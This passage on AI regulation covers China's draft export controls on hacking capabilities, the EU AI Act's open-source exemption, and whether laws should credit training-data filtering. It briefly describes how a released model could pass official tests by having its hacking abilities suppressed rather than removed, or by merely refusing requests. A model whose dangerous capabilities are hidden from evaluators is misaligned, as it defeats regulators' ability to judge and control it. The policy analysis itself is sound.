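China's draft export controls would apply to the hacking technology itself. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and central government systems. The Indian Express reported that China published it for comment about a week before Moonshot announced its restrictions, though the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers would have a strong legal reason to weaken their models' hacking abilities before release. Since several of the best open models are Chinese, this could reduce the supply of unrestricted models more than any one company's decision. The effect would depend on how officials tested models, particularly whether they tested them after fine-tuning. If they tested only the published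 version, developers could pass by suppressing the hacking abilities without removing them.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to TechCentral.ie. A model that does pose systemic risk has to meet all the requirements, whatever its licence. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption ends where frontier models begin. The European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta has refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies the rules.

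The exemption therefore depends on the licence and the level of risk, not on whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning. Filtering might still help a developer qualify if regulators accepted it as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk. Neither TechCentral.ie nor Constantin describes a duty to make safeguards resistant to tampering, but both are news articles, and the detailed provisions of the Act or the code could contain such a duty.

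A law that gave companies credit for filtering training data would have to require tests of the model after fine-tuning and with the removed documents supplied. Otherwise a company could claim credit for a model that merely refuses requests, or for a filter like the one that removed half of OpenAI's biology data and had no substantial effect.
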